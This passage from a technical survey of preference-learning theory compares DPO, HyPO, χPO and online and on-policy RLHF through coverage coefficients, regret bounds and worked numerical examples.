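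| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

The gains fit the theory, since HyPO changes only the part of DPO that the counterexample relies on. But the theory's bound is too loose to predict their size. An average log-ratio of 49 means that the policy makes some responses at least 10^21 times as likely as the reference model does, and the bound is multiplied by that factor.

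HyPO also needed more computation than DPO, taking four to five hours to train compared with one to two. Its win rate was still below that of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Song and colleagues concluded that their theory might not explain every advantage of reinforcement learning, and suggested that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### A stronger penalty instead of fresh responses

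Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak. They give an example with four responses, all of which the reference model can give. With 10,000 labels, it looks like this:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 0.005% | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.005% | 0 | 1 |
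| a₃ | 49.99% | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two reward functions is correct. There is about a 13% chance that no label includes a₁ or a₂, in which case both functions fit the data equally well. If the learner then picks the wrong one, DPO with β = 0.05 gives a₂ 69% of the time and falls 0.34 short of a policy that always gives a₀. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model and exact optimisation returns the same policy, so sampling fresh responses doesn't help.

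In this small problem, raising β to 0.1 would cut the shortfall to about 0.01. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate problem in which DPO fails at every β.

Their alternative, χPO, changes one term in DPO's loss. Wherever DPO has log(π/π_ref), χPO has

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Up to constants, the chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio C* from the previous section, so χPO penalises poor coverage directly, which makes it a form of pessimism. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the best policy under the new penalty can make a response at most roughly 20 times as likely as the reference model does, compared with 490 million times under the KL penalty alone. In the four-response example, χPO with the same mistaken reward and the same β gives a₂ 0.05% of the time and a₀ 99.9% of the time.

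Huang and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, χPO's average reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π* by at most

c · V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(C* · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

where c is a constant, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V_max limits the differences between implied rewards. The candidates must include the best policy under the new penalty. The developer must also set β using C*, which is unknown in practice. A choice that works without it replaces √C* by C*.

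χPO samples no fresh responses, yet it needs data that cover only the comparison policy. The separation therefore reflects DPO's need for global coverage, which offline learning in general doesn't share. χPO does rely on V_max, a kind of limit that Song and colleagues didn't assume for DPO. But Huang and colleagues show that the same limit would help DPO much less, because the best policy under a KL penalty can itself have an exponentially large ratio, so any class that contains it has poor coverage.

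The constants are still too large to give a useful guarantee for language models. The number of labels is proportional to e^(4R_max), which is 55 when R_max is 1 and 490 million when it is 5. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, log |Π| is about 11 billion. The theorem also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, which may be circular, Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can succeed with single-policy coverage alone, even when it only has to choose between two preference models.

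In their experiments on TL;DR with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, χPO mainly made training more robust:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard DPO setup, and the difference between DPO and χPO there is within the noise. A developer who tunes DPO well and stops training early gains little from χPO on this task.

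### Why two stages can win with the same information

A reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in its labels, and sampling from the policy can't add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the separation theorem, asked in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why reinforcement learning still tends to do better than DPO.

They first proved that both methods have the same solutions, regardless of coverage or the number of labels, if the reward models and policies can represent exactly the same reward functions and optimisation is exact. With a reference model, the policy class must also contain the unrestricted optimum. This is consistent with the three-response example, where the difference came from limiting the rewards for only one of the methods.

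Swamy and colleagues then compared the methods on TL;DR, using DPO's loss for both to rule out differences between optimisers. The offline version trained on the human labels. For the other version, they trained a reward model on the same labels, sampled 25 responses per prompt from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a new training pair. This version won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the number of human labels. Nearly tripling the number of generated pairs also made almost no difference. Because both versions had the same kind of penalty, Swamy and colleagues consider poor regularisation a contributing factor but not the whole explanation.

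Their preferred explanation is that judging a finished answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to score complete responses. A policy has to choose each token in light of everything that could follow it. With β = 1 and no reference model, the score behind each choice is

Q(text so far, next token) = log Σ exp(r(complete response))

where the sum runs over every possible continuation. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model needs fewer labels than the policy would. Reinforcement learning then works out the policy by computation, which uses no labels. In effect, it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues proved that fitting the labels directly over this smaller set would give the same result, but they know of no practical way to do that without the two stages.

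The explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when writing is as easy as judging. They tested this in two ways:

- With summaries of only two words, the second stage improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so coverage is also easier and the theory of Song and colleagues would probably predict the same.
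- With a reward that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the right order, the second stage gave no improvement. A judge must know the human summary to apply this reward, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out. The summaries were not cut to two words here, so this is the better test.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that the rewards implied by a policy generalise worse than those of a separate reward model, even with the same data, loss and underlying language model. But they present evidence against the claim that the difficulty of writing causes this.

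Fitting a reward model first and then a policy provably needs fewer labels than DPO in at least one setting. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) constructed a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, because its parameterisation hides the fact that most features are irrelevant. A reward model restricted to k features has an error of order k log(d)/n. If 10 of 4,096 features matter, this bound is about 50 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants. However, finding the best k features is computationally hard in general. The practical substitute, which penalises the total size of the weights, only guarantees an error of order √(k log(d)/n). With the same numbers, this guarantee is below DPO's lower bound only up to about 200,000 labels.

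Shi and colleagues also show that either method can have the advantage, depending on what the reward model and policy class can represent. With unlimited data, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class doesn't contain the best policy. DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning if the policy class contains the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward. The second case can arise when developers use a reward model much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

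## How fast does regret grow when labels are collected during learning?

A learner that collects labels during training can use each one to choose the next comparison, so it doesn't depend on a fixed dataset that happens to cover the best response. But it has to show people responses that may turn out to be poor, and regret measures how far these fall short of the best response. Theorists first studied the regret of learning from comparisons in the dueling bandit problem.

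### Two responses and one label

In a dueling bandit, which Yue and co-authors studied in 2012, the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one wins. The contextual version adds a prompt that changes each round, which makes it the same problem as RLHF where each action is a whole response.

Because the learner shows two responses, theorists define regret in several ways. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) uses the average shortfall of the two responses. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) also defines weak regret, which counts only the shortfall of the better one. In the two-answer example, a learner that keeps comparing A with B has no weak regret, but its average regret keeps growing. To keep average regret low, the learner must eventually show pairs in which both responses are close to the best.

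In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to √T over T rounds. Suppose two responses differ in reward by Δ. Finding out which is better takes on the order of 1/Δ² labels, and each round adds at most Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. If the learner never finds out, its regret is at most ΔT. The smaller of these two totals is largest when Δ is 1/√T, where both equal √T. Over 10,000 rounds, this worst-case difference is about 0.01, and even 10,000 labels would estimate it with a standard error of 0.02.

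Regret of order √T corresponds to 1/ε² labels, by the earlier conversion from regret to final error. Under some conditions, a KL penalty reduces the growth of regret to a logarithm of T.

### Why total uncertainty is limited

Saha and Gopalan achieved the √T rate for linear rewards with d known features and unknown weights θ. Their algorithm starts with random comparisons until it has some data in every direction. From then on, it fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood in each round. Let z_t be the feature difference between the two responses compared in round t, and let V_t be the sum of the outer products of all earlier differences with themselves. With high probability, every round satisfies

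‖θ̂_t − θ‖ in the norm of V_t ≤ ρ, where ρ is of order κ√(d log T)

As before, 1/κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. The values of θ that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in directions that the learner has often compared and wide in the others. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimated reward difference for a pair with feature difference z is wrong by at most

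ρ · u(z), where u(z) = √(zᵀ V_t^(−1) z)

This quantity is the uncertainty bonus. The algorithm uses it in two steps:

1. Keep every response that might still be the best, meaning that its estimated advantage over each rival plus the bonus for that pair is positive.
2. Among the remaining responses, compare the two with the largest u(z).

The first step is a form of optimism because it removes a response only when the estimates rule it out as the best. It always keeps the best response. Any other response it keeps has an estimated disadvantage to the best response of at most the bonus for that pair, so its true disadvantage is at most twice the bonus. The algorithm compares the pair with the largest bonus, so the regret in round t is at most 2ρ · u(z_t). Regret in a round can therefore be large only when the comparison is very informative.

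The remaining step is to show that u(z_t) cannot stay large. With a single feature and a difference of 1 in every round, V_t is t and u² is 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like log T and reaches only 9.8 after 10,000 rounds. With d features, the determinant of V_t plays the same role, because

det V_(t+1) = det V_t · (1 + u(z_t)²)

A comparison with uncertainty u multiplies the determinant by 1 + u². But feature differences have bounded length, so the determinant can grow only to about (T/d)^d, and its logarithm to about d log(T/d). Since u² ≤ 2 log(1 + u²) when u is at most 1, the squared uncertainties sum to at most about 2d log(T/d). This is the elliptical-potential argument. By Cauchy-Schwarz again, the uncertainties sum to at most about √(2dT log(T/d)). Multiplying this by 2ρ gives regret of order κd√T, up to logarithms.

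According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), Saha proved a near-optimal guarantee for K responses per prompt in 2021, and Bengs and co-authors proved the d√T rate for linear rewards in 2022. Saha and Gopalan also have a second algorithm whose regret grows as √(dT log K). For 100-token responses, log K is about 1,100, which is smaller than d for a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 features. But this algorithm computes a confidence interval for every pair of responses, which is impossible with 10^470 responses.

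Regret of κd√T corresponds to about κ²d²/ε² labels, compared with κ²dΛ²/ε² for the pessimistic offline bound. If these upper bounds are a fair guide, collecting labels during learning requires fewer of them when Λ² is larger than d. In the two-answer example, Λ² is 500 and d is 1, so the online bound is 500 times smaller. With 4,096 features and a dataset that covers the best policy perfectly (Λ = 1), the online bound is 4,096 times larger. Exploration removes the need for the dataset to cover the best policy, but it has to search every direction in which a better response might lie.

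### Rewards that are not linear

The eluder dimension generalises d to other classes of reward function. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, define it as the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which earlier inputs never settle the value of the next one. Formally, there must be some ε′ ≥ ε such that, for every input x_i in the sequence, the class contains two functions f and g with

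√( Σ_(j<i) (f(x_j) − g(x_j))² ) ≤ ε′ and |f(x_i) − g(x_i)| ≥ ε′

Two reward functions can nearly agree on every response the learner has seen yet disagree on a new one. The eluder dimension limits how many times this can happen. For rewards that are linear in d features, it is about d, up to logarithmic factors. If every response can have any reward regardless of the others, it is the number of responses, because one response's reward gives no information about another's.

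Even in the linear case, u can exceed a chosen threshold many times. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the maximum number. For a threshold of 0.1, differences of length at most 1 and the standard regularisation, the maximum is about 1,400 times per feature, or 5.7 million times for 4,096 features. If the learner explores one feature at a time, u actually exceeds the threshold 99 times per feature, or about 400,000 times in total.

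Computation is a separate difficulty. Saha and Krishnamurthy's *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) gives an algorithm that achieves the optimal rate for general classes of preference function, under a stricter definition of regret. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the learner has a subroutine for online regression over the class.

### Preferences over trajectories

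In tasks such as games and robotics, people compare whole trajectories, and the learner may also have to discover how its actions change the state. Novoseller and co-authors (2020) drew two policies at random according to how likely each is to be the best. Xu and co-authors (2020) passed the comparisons to an existing dueling-bandit algorithm. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) extended the confidence-ellipsoid argument to trajectories, and *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extended optimism to general classes of models. The last column of the table below follows the assessment in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023).

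| Work | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Efficient to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and co-authors | Finitely many states and actions; preferences depend on total reward | Regret eventually grows more slowly than T; no rate for finite T | Possibly |
| Xu and co-authors | Finitely many states and actions; strong stochastic transitivity and a stochastic triangle inequality | Final error at most ε; no regret bound | Yes |
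| Pacchiano and colleagues | Finitely many states and actions; Bradley-Terry model; reward linear in d trajectory features | Regret of order κd√T if transitions are known; otherwise, additional √T terms that grow with the numbers of states, actions and steps | No |
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues | General classes of transition and preference models | Regret of order √T in the linear case, close to a lower bound | No |

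Strong stochastic transitivity means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Under the triangle inequality, A's margin over C is at most A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. Xu and co-authors need these conditions because they don't assume a formula that connects rewards to labels.

Pacchiano and colleagues keep every policy that no other policy clearly beats, then run the two policies whose difference in average features is most uncertain. If the transitions are known, as they are with language models, the regret bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. But the algorithm has to search over all policies that can depend on the whole history, which are far too many to list.

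The factor κ also becomes a serious problem in long tasks. If each step can earn up to one unit of reward, κ is about 22,000 for a task of only ten steps.

### Turning preferences into rewards

Wang and colleagues asked whether learning from preferences needs a separate theory at all. Their method lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which expects numerical rewards, learn from comparisons:

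1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory τ₀ as a fixed reference.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, check every reward function that is still consistent with the labels. If they all nearly agree on the difference between τ and τ₀, return that difference without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, ask for many comparisons of τ with τ₀. Convert the win rate into a reward difference by inverting the logistic function, return that number, and discard the reward functions that do not fit it.

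The eluder dimension limits how often the third step can happen. If the algorithm tolerates small reward errors, it needs exactly as many interactions with the environment as it would with real rewards. It needs on the order of κ²d²/g² labels, where d is now the eluder dimension of the reward class and g is the reward error it tolerates.

For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, in which people compare single actions, this means about H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² labels. Wang and colleagues stress that the number of labels does not grow with the number of episodes, but it can still be larger. With 20 states, five actions and ten steps, the formulas give at least 160 times as many labels as episodes, since κ is never below 4. They also adapted an optimistic algorithm to use preferences directly, which reduced the dependence on the eluder dimension from cubic to linear in one setting.

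The result suggests that preferences make learning less efficient, but not fundamentally harder. Much of the lost efficiency comes from κ², which also appears in the offline bound. The method also needs independent labels when it repeats a comparison, so it would not work with a deterministic AI judge.

Wang and colleagues proved that some condition of this kind is necessary. If the learner does not know the function that connects reward differences to win rates, or if annotators always choose the better trajectory, the labels may not be enough to identify the best policy. Suppose one action always leads to a middling outcome, while another leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. Perfectly consistent labels show how the three outcomes rank, but not which action has the higher expected reward.

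The KL penalty creates the same problem for language models, because the best policy depends on the size of reward differences. If a judge in the two-answer example always prefers B, the labels do not show whether B's advantage is 0.405 or 5. At β = 1, the best policy gives B 0.15% of the time in the first case and 13% in the second.

### Regret against labels

Wu and Sun designed an algorithm for tasks with linear structure that has low regret and runs in polynomial time. It adds random noise to its reward estimates instead of calculating bonuses. The noise is larger where the algorithm is less certain, so poorly understood options sometimes look best. Each round, the algorithm pairs a trajectory from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. It asks for a label only if reward models drawn at random around its estimate disagree enough about the pair.

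The threshold for asking controls a trade-off. For any exponent a between 0 and 1/2, the algorithm can have regret of order T^(1−a) with T^(2a) labels. A lower bound by Sekhari and co-authors shows that no algorithm can improve on these powers of T in general. Ignoring all other factors, a million rounds give:

| Labels | Total regret | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
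| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | about 32,000 | 0.032 |

In every row, the number of labels is one divided by the square of the average regret. Reaching accuracy ε therefore still takes on the order of 1/ε² labels when the learner skips some label requests, though skipping lets it run for many more rounds than it has labels. The learner can save more labels when one response is clearly best.

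The other factors are large. The label bound contains d⁴, which is about 280 trillion for 4,096 features. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H is probably loose.

### One policy exploits and another explores

Xiong and colleagues aim only for a good final policy, which lets them give the two responses different purposes. Their algorithm collects labels in large batches and uses two policies in each:

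- The main policy maximises the estimated reward minus the usual KL penalty, without any bonus for exploration.
- The second policy, which they call the enhancer, maximises the uncertainty of its feature difference from the main policy. Its KL divergence from the main policy, multiplied by β, must not exceed this uncertainty bonus.

The limit on the enhancer keeps it from producing strange responses merely because they are unfamiliar. With high probability, the best policy also satisfies the limit. The main policy's shortfall is at most the uncertainty in comparing it with the best policy. The enhancer is the policy within the limit whose comparison with the main policy is most uncertain, so the shortfall is small whenever the enhancer's uncertainty is small. By the elliptical-potential argument, that uncertainty must be small in at least one of about d log d batches.

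Xiong and colleagues proved that batches of κ²d/ε² labels are enough for one of the main policies to be within ε of the best. The total number of labels is of order κ²d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and the guarantee doesn't depend on coverage from an existing dataset. The developer still has to use a validation set to identify the good policy.

With ten features, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 36 batches of about 26,000 labels each, ignoring constants. With 4,096 features, they give about 44,000 batches of 11 million labels each. Anthropic's online collection had about five batches and 22,000 labels in total.

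The enhancer is also difficult to compute for a neural network, because the network's uncertainty has no simple formula. Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as comparing models from different stages of training, or sampling n responses from the main policy and using the one with the highest estimated reward. The second method keeps the KL divergence below log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for eight samples, but it favours responses that already look good rather than uncertain ones. Other researchers build optimism into DPO's loss, which avoids a separate estimate of uncertainty.

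### When only the final outcome is visible

A label on a whole trajectory does not show which step made it better. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia et al., 2025) studies how much this matters when the learner sees only a noisy total reward at the end. Its main bound uses coverability, C_cov, which is the coverage coefficient of the best possible data source for a whole class of policies. If the total reward is at most 1, the learner needs about C_cov · d · H³/ε² episodes. Here d measures the size of the function classes, which must contain the true reward and value functions and be rich enough for dynamic programming.

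This is only about H times the best comparable bound for a learner that sees a reward at every step. Ren and Xie found a similar increase offline, where having a single label per trajectory adds a factor of H that no algorithm can avoid.

To work out which steps matter, the algorithm follows its current policy for the first h steps and a reference policy for the rest, and repeats this for every h. When the labels are preferences, it compares each of these trajectories with one from the reference policy. It achieves the same rate, up to constants from the Bradley-Terry model. It must also choose the reward and value functions together. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a learner that first fits a reward model and then adds optimism to its value estimates can keep collecting uninformative data forever. Ordinary RLHF also fits the reward model separately.

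If coverability is poor, learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more episodes. Chen, Jia and colleagues constructed a class of two-step problems with known transitions and d features. A learner that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, but one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d to get within 0.1 of the best policy.

A simple example shows how this can happen. The learner chooses a direction a, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Let x be its inner product with an unknown direction θ, also of length 1. The rewards are:

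- Step one: (1 − x)/4
- Step two: (1 + x)/4 + max(0, x − 1/2)
- Total: 1/2 + max(0, x − 1/2)

The step-one reward is linear in a, so a learner that sees it can quickly estimate θ. In the total reward, the linear parts cancel, and every direction with x below 1/2 earns the same. With 100 features, fewer than four random directions in a million have x above 1/2, and with 1,000 features the share is below 10^−54. Preferences don't help, because when two directions both have x below 1/2, each is equally likely to be preferred. The coverability bound doesn't help either, since no single data source can cover so many unrelated directions.

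This problem arises for language models only if the reward of a complete response is hard to learn. If that reward is linear in known features, the elliptical-potential argument applies directly to whole responses, and the learner does not need each token's contribution to the reward.

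## Does sampling from the current model save labels without deliberate exploration?

The exploring algorithms in the previous section choose some comparisons because their outcome is uncertain. On-policy collection instead samples every pair from the current policy.

In the two-answer example, suppose β is about 0.059, so that the best policy gives A and B equally often. A first batch of 75,000 labels from the reference model contains about 150 comparisons of A with B, enough to estimate B's advantage of 0.405 with a standard error of about 0.17. The policy trained on these labels divides the estimate by β, so its log-odds of B have a standard error of about 2.8. Even if the estimate is one standard error too low, this policy gives B 5.5% of the time, and about one in ten pairs sampled from it compares A with B, instead of one in 500 under the reference model.

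On-policy sampling saves labels only after the first batch, which needs as many as it would offline. Estimating the log-odds of B to within 0.1 takes about 120,000 comparisons of A with B. Collecting these offline requires 60 million labels. With on-policy sampling, about half of all pairs are useful once the policy is close to the best one, so the total is a little over 300,000 labels.

### Coverage that changes during training

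Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. They assume Bradley-Terry labels and policies of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩)

where the features φ are fixed and have length at most 1, and the best policy's parameters θ* have length at most R. The true reward is then β⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. R therefore limits the size of the reward weights divided by β, and it grows as β shrinks.

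In each round, the learner samples n pairs from its current policy, has them labelled, and minimises the DPO loss on this new batch alone.

Their coverage coefficient compares how much the features of responses vary under a policy π and under the best policy π*. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of π's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coefficient of π is the smallest C for which V(π*) is at most C · V(π) in every direction. In the two-answer example, the variance is 0.25 under the best policy and 0.001 under the reference model, so the reference model's coefficient is 250.

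C(r) is the largest coefficient among policies whose parameters are within r of θ*. It equals 1 when r is zero and is at most e^(2r). C on its own means C(R), which is an upper bound on the reference model's coefficient.

### Why more offline labels help so slowly

Kim and colleagues prove that an offline learner may need on the order of C/ε² labels to estimate θ* to within ε. The bound applies to any method that uses only labelled pairs from the reference model, including DPO.

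The hard problems in the proof resemble the two-answer example. The best policy gives d responses almost equally often, while the reference model gives one of them nearly all the time. With R = 7 and ten responses, the reference model gives the common response 99.2% of the time and each of the others about 0.09% of the time. Most pairs therefore compare the common response with itself, however many labels the learner collects. If R measures length as the sum of absolute values, C is about e^R in these problems, or about 1,100 for R = 7.

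### How each batch improves the next

For on-policy DPO, suppose the current parameters are within r_k of θ*. With high probability, the next parameters are within r_(k+1), where

r_(k+1)² = A · C(r_k) / n

and A collects the constants and a logarithm. The proof has three main steps:

1. Maximum likelihood predicts the win rates of pairs from the current policy with a mean squared error of order d/n.
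2. Because the logistic curve flattens, converting win rates into reward differences multiplies the error by up to about e^(4βR).
3. The mean squared error in the reward difference between two independent responses is twice the variance of the reward error under the current policy. The coverage coefficient converts this into a limit on the variance under the best policy, and from there into a limit on the parameter error.

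A smaller r_k gives a smaller C(r_k), which makes r_(k+1) smaller again. Setting β to 1/R and dropping every other constant leaves A = R². With R = 7, C(r) = e^r and batches of 4,900 labels, the formula gives:

| Round | Error limit before the round | Coverage coefficient | Error limit after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,097 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
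| 5 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

Coverage is almost perfect after three rounds. The error then levels off near √(R²/n), or 0.1, because 4,900 labels provide limited information even when the data source is perfect.

### What "exponential separation" means

To reach error ε, each batch must be about as large as the larger of R²/ε² and C, and the learner needs about log(R/ε) rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of labels is

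the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

Kim and colleagues call this an "exponential separation in overhead" compared with C/ε² offline. Overhead here means the number of labels divided by C, which is 1/ε² offline and log(R/ε) on-policy. But that comparison leaves out the R²/ε² term, which becomes the larger on-policy term as ε shrinks, so both totals eventually grow as 1/ε². The remaining difference is that C multiplies 1/ε² offline but appears in a separate term on-policy.

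With R = 7 and C = 1,097, and ignoring constants, the label counts are:

| ε | Offline | On-policy, equal batches | On-policy, large first and last batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| 0.3 | 12,000 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 110,000 | 25,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 million | 3.4 million | 490,000 |

The third column multiplies the batch size by the number of rounds, which is five for ε = 0.1. The last column uses a second result from the same paper. If coverage improves fast enough as the error falls, the learner needs about C labels in the first batch, about R²/ε² in the last, and only small batches in between. The table leaves out these small batches.

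On-policy collection saves no labels at ε = 1. At high accuracy, the label count in the last column is smaller than the offline count by a factor of C/R², which is 22 here and no longer depends on ε. This factor can be exponential in R, since C can be about e^R.

The numbers in the offline column may be too low because they come from a lower bound. Applying the formula for r_(k+1) to a single batch from the reference model gives R²C/ε² labels, or 5.4 million for ε = 0.1.

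The constants favour offline collection. In the hard problems, A is 52 · e⁴ · d³R² times a logarithm when β is 1/R, while the full offline lower bound is of order d²C/ε². If the unspecified constant in the lower bound is one, the proof guarantees a saving with ten features only when C/R² is above about 28,000, before counting logarithms, which requires R to be at least about 16. For R = 7, the theorem shows how on-policy collection could help but doesn't guarantee a saving.

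Requiring a parameter error of at most ε is also stricter than requiring a shortfall of at most ε in J. The shortfall equals β times the KL divergence from the best policy, and Kim and colleagues show that this divergence is at most the squared parameter error. With β = 1/7, a parameter error of 0.1 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.0014. An error of 0.26 is enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, and for that error the formulas give about 16,000 labels offline and 4,400 on-policy with equal batches. As the target shortfall s shrinks, both totals eventually grow as 1/s instead of 1/s².

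### What the proof needs

- The first batch must contain about C labels, because the learner has nothing but the reference model to sample from at the start. If the reward weights have length 1 and β is 0.05, R is 20 and C can be 485 million. On-policy sampling is then no help, since the learner can't afford the first batch. A variant from the same paper avoids the dependence on C by adding specially chosen comparisons to each batch.
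- The policy class must contain the best policy, and the features must stay fixed. This describes training only a model's last layer.
- Rewards must be bounded. The totals above assume that βR is about 1. If it is 2.5, which allows reward differences of up to 5, the factor e^(4βR) is 22,000.
- The best policy must give varied responses. Its feature variance must be at least some λ > 0 in every direction, and the bound on squared error is proportional to 1/λ. With d features, λ is at most about 1/d. If β is so small that the best policy almost always gives the same response, λ is close to zero and the bound is useless.
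- The annotators must follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward.

### How the choice of pairs changes the speed

On-policy DPO draws both responses from the current policy, but the learner could use that policy to sample pairs in another way. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) proves that DPO converges linearly if it draws both responses uniformly from all possible responses, so each gradient step reduces the error by at least a constant factor. With the paper's own sampler, convergence is quadratic, so each step roughly squares a small error. Halving an error of 0.1 at each step gives 0.05 and then 0.025, while squaring it gives 0.01 and then 0.0001.

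Their sampler corrects for the flattening of the logistic curve. Let D be the reward difference that the current policy implies for a pair. DPO's gradient for that pair is approximately the remaining error in D multiplied by the slope of the curve at D, so the policy learns slowly from pairs with a large difference. The sampler therefore chooses each pair with a probability proportional to one over the slope, which is

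2 + e^D + e^(−D)

The slope then cancels, so the gradient becomes proportional to the remaining error, and a step of the right size removes all of that error except a squared term. A pair with an implied difference of 5 is sampled 38 times as often as a pair with no difference.

This result does not show that the sampler saves labels. As Kim and colleagues point out, it assumes exact gradients, which would take unlimited labels, and a separate parameter for every response. With real labels, the pairs the sampler favours are the least informative. If one response wins 99.3% of the time, a label provides about 38 times less information than for an even match.

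### When training makes coverage worse

If the first batch is too small, on-policy DPO can make a mistake that the next batch is unlikely to correct. In the two-answer example with β at 0.059, 5,000 labels contain about ten comparisons of A with B. Although people prefer B 60% of the time, there is a 17% chance that B wins at most four of the ten. If that happens and R is 6.9, the fitted policy gives B one time in a million. The next batch then has about a 1% chance of containing B, and without B its labels cannot correct the mistake.

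Coverage can also get worse without any noise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage collapse. Its theory assumes that the learner observes a numerical reward for each response, not a preference label, so it applies most directly to reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. Its bounds are on the number of sampled responses and gradient steps.

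They measure coverage by the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, averaged over prompts. They then study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO, which takes small steps in the direction that increases average reward. With a separate parameter for each response, a step changes each parameter in proportion to

(probability of the response) × (its reward − average reward)

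A common response that is slightly better than average can therefore gain on a rare one that is much better. For example:

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 10% | 9.8% |
| Second best | 0.9 | 60% | 66.6% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 23.5% |

The average reward rises from 0.64 to 0.70, but the best response becomes rarer. Here the loss is small and later steps reverse it.

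Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which the reference model gives the best response at least one time in six. During training, the expected number of samples needed from the current model to see that response rises to exp(c/√ε), where c is a constant and ε is the allowed gap from the highest possible reward, even as the average reward keeps increasing. REINFORCE then needs at least a similar number of steps to get within ε of the highest possible reward and stay there. Sampling 20 responses from the reference model and keeping the best one would miss the best response less than 3% of the time.

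This happens even with exact gradients, and the usual KL penalty doesn't prevent it. For the policy to get within ε of the highest reward, the penalty's coefficient β must be of order ε or smaller. The penalty is then too weak to pull the policy back until the probability of the best response is close to zero.

### Resetting the reference model

Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. If the learner solves each round exactly, the policy after t rounds is

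π_t(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is still the original reference model. The probability of a best response never falls, and the average reward is within β · log(C_ref)/t of the maximum, where C_ref is the original model's coverage coefficient. Each round makes only a modest change, but the changes add up.

Huang and colleagues proved that nearly the same guarantee holds if each round is solved only approximately. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the original model does. With C_ref = 6, β = 1 and a target of ε = 0.05, the theorem requires 50 resets and covers at least 77% of prompts. But each round must be solved very accurately, to within a KL divergence of about 2 × 10^−7 of its exact solution.

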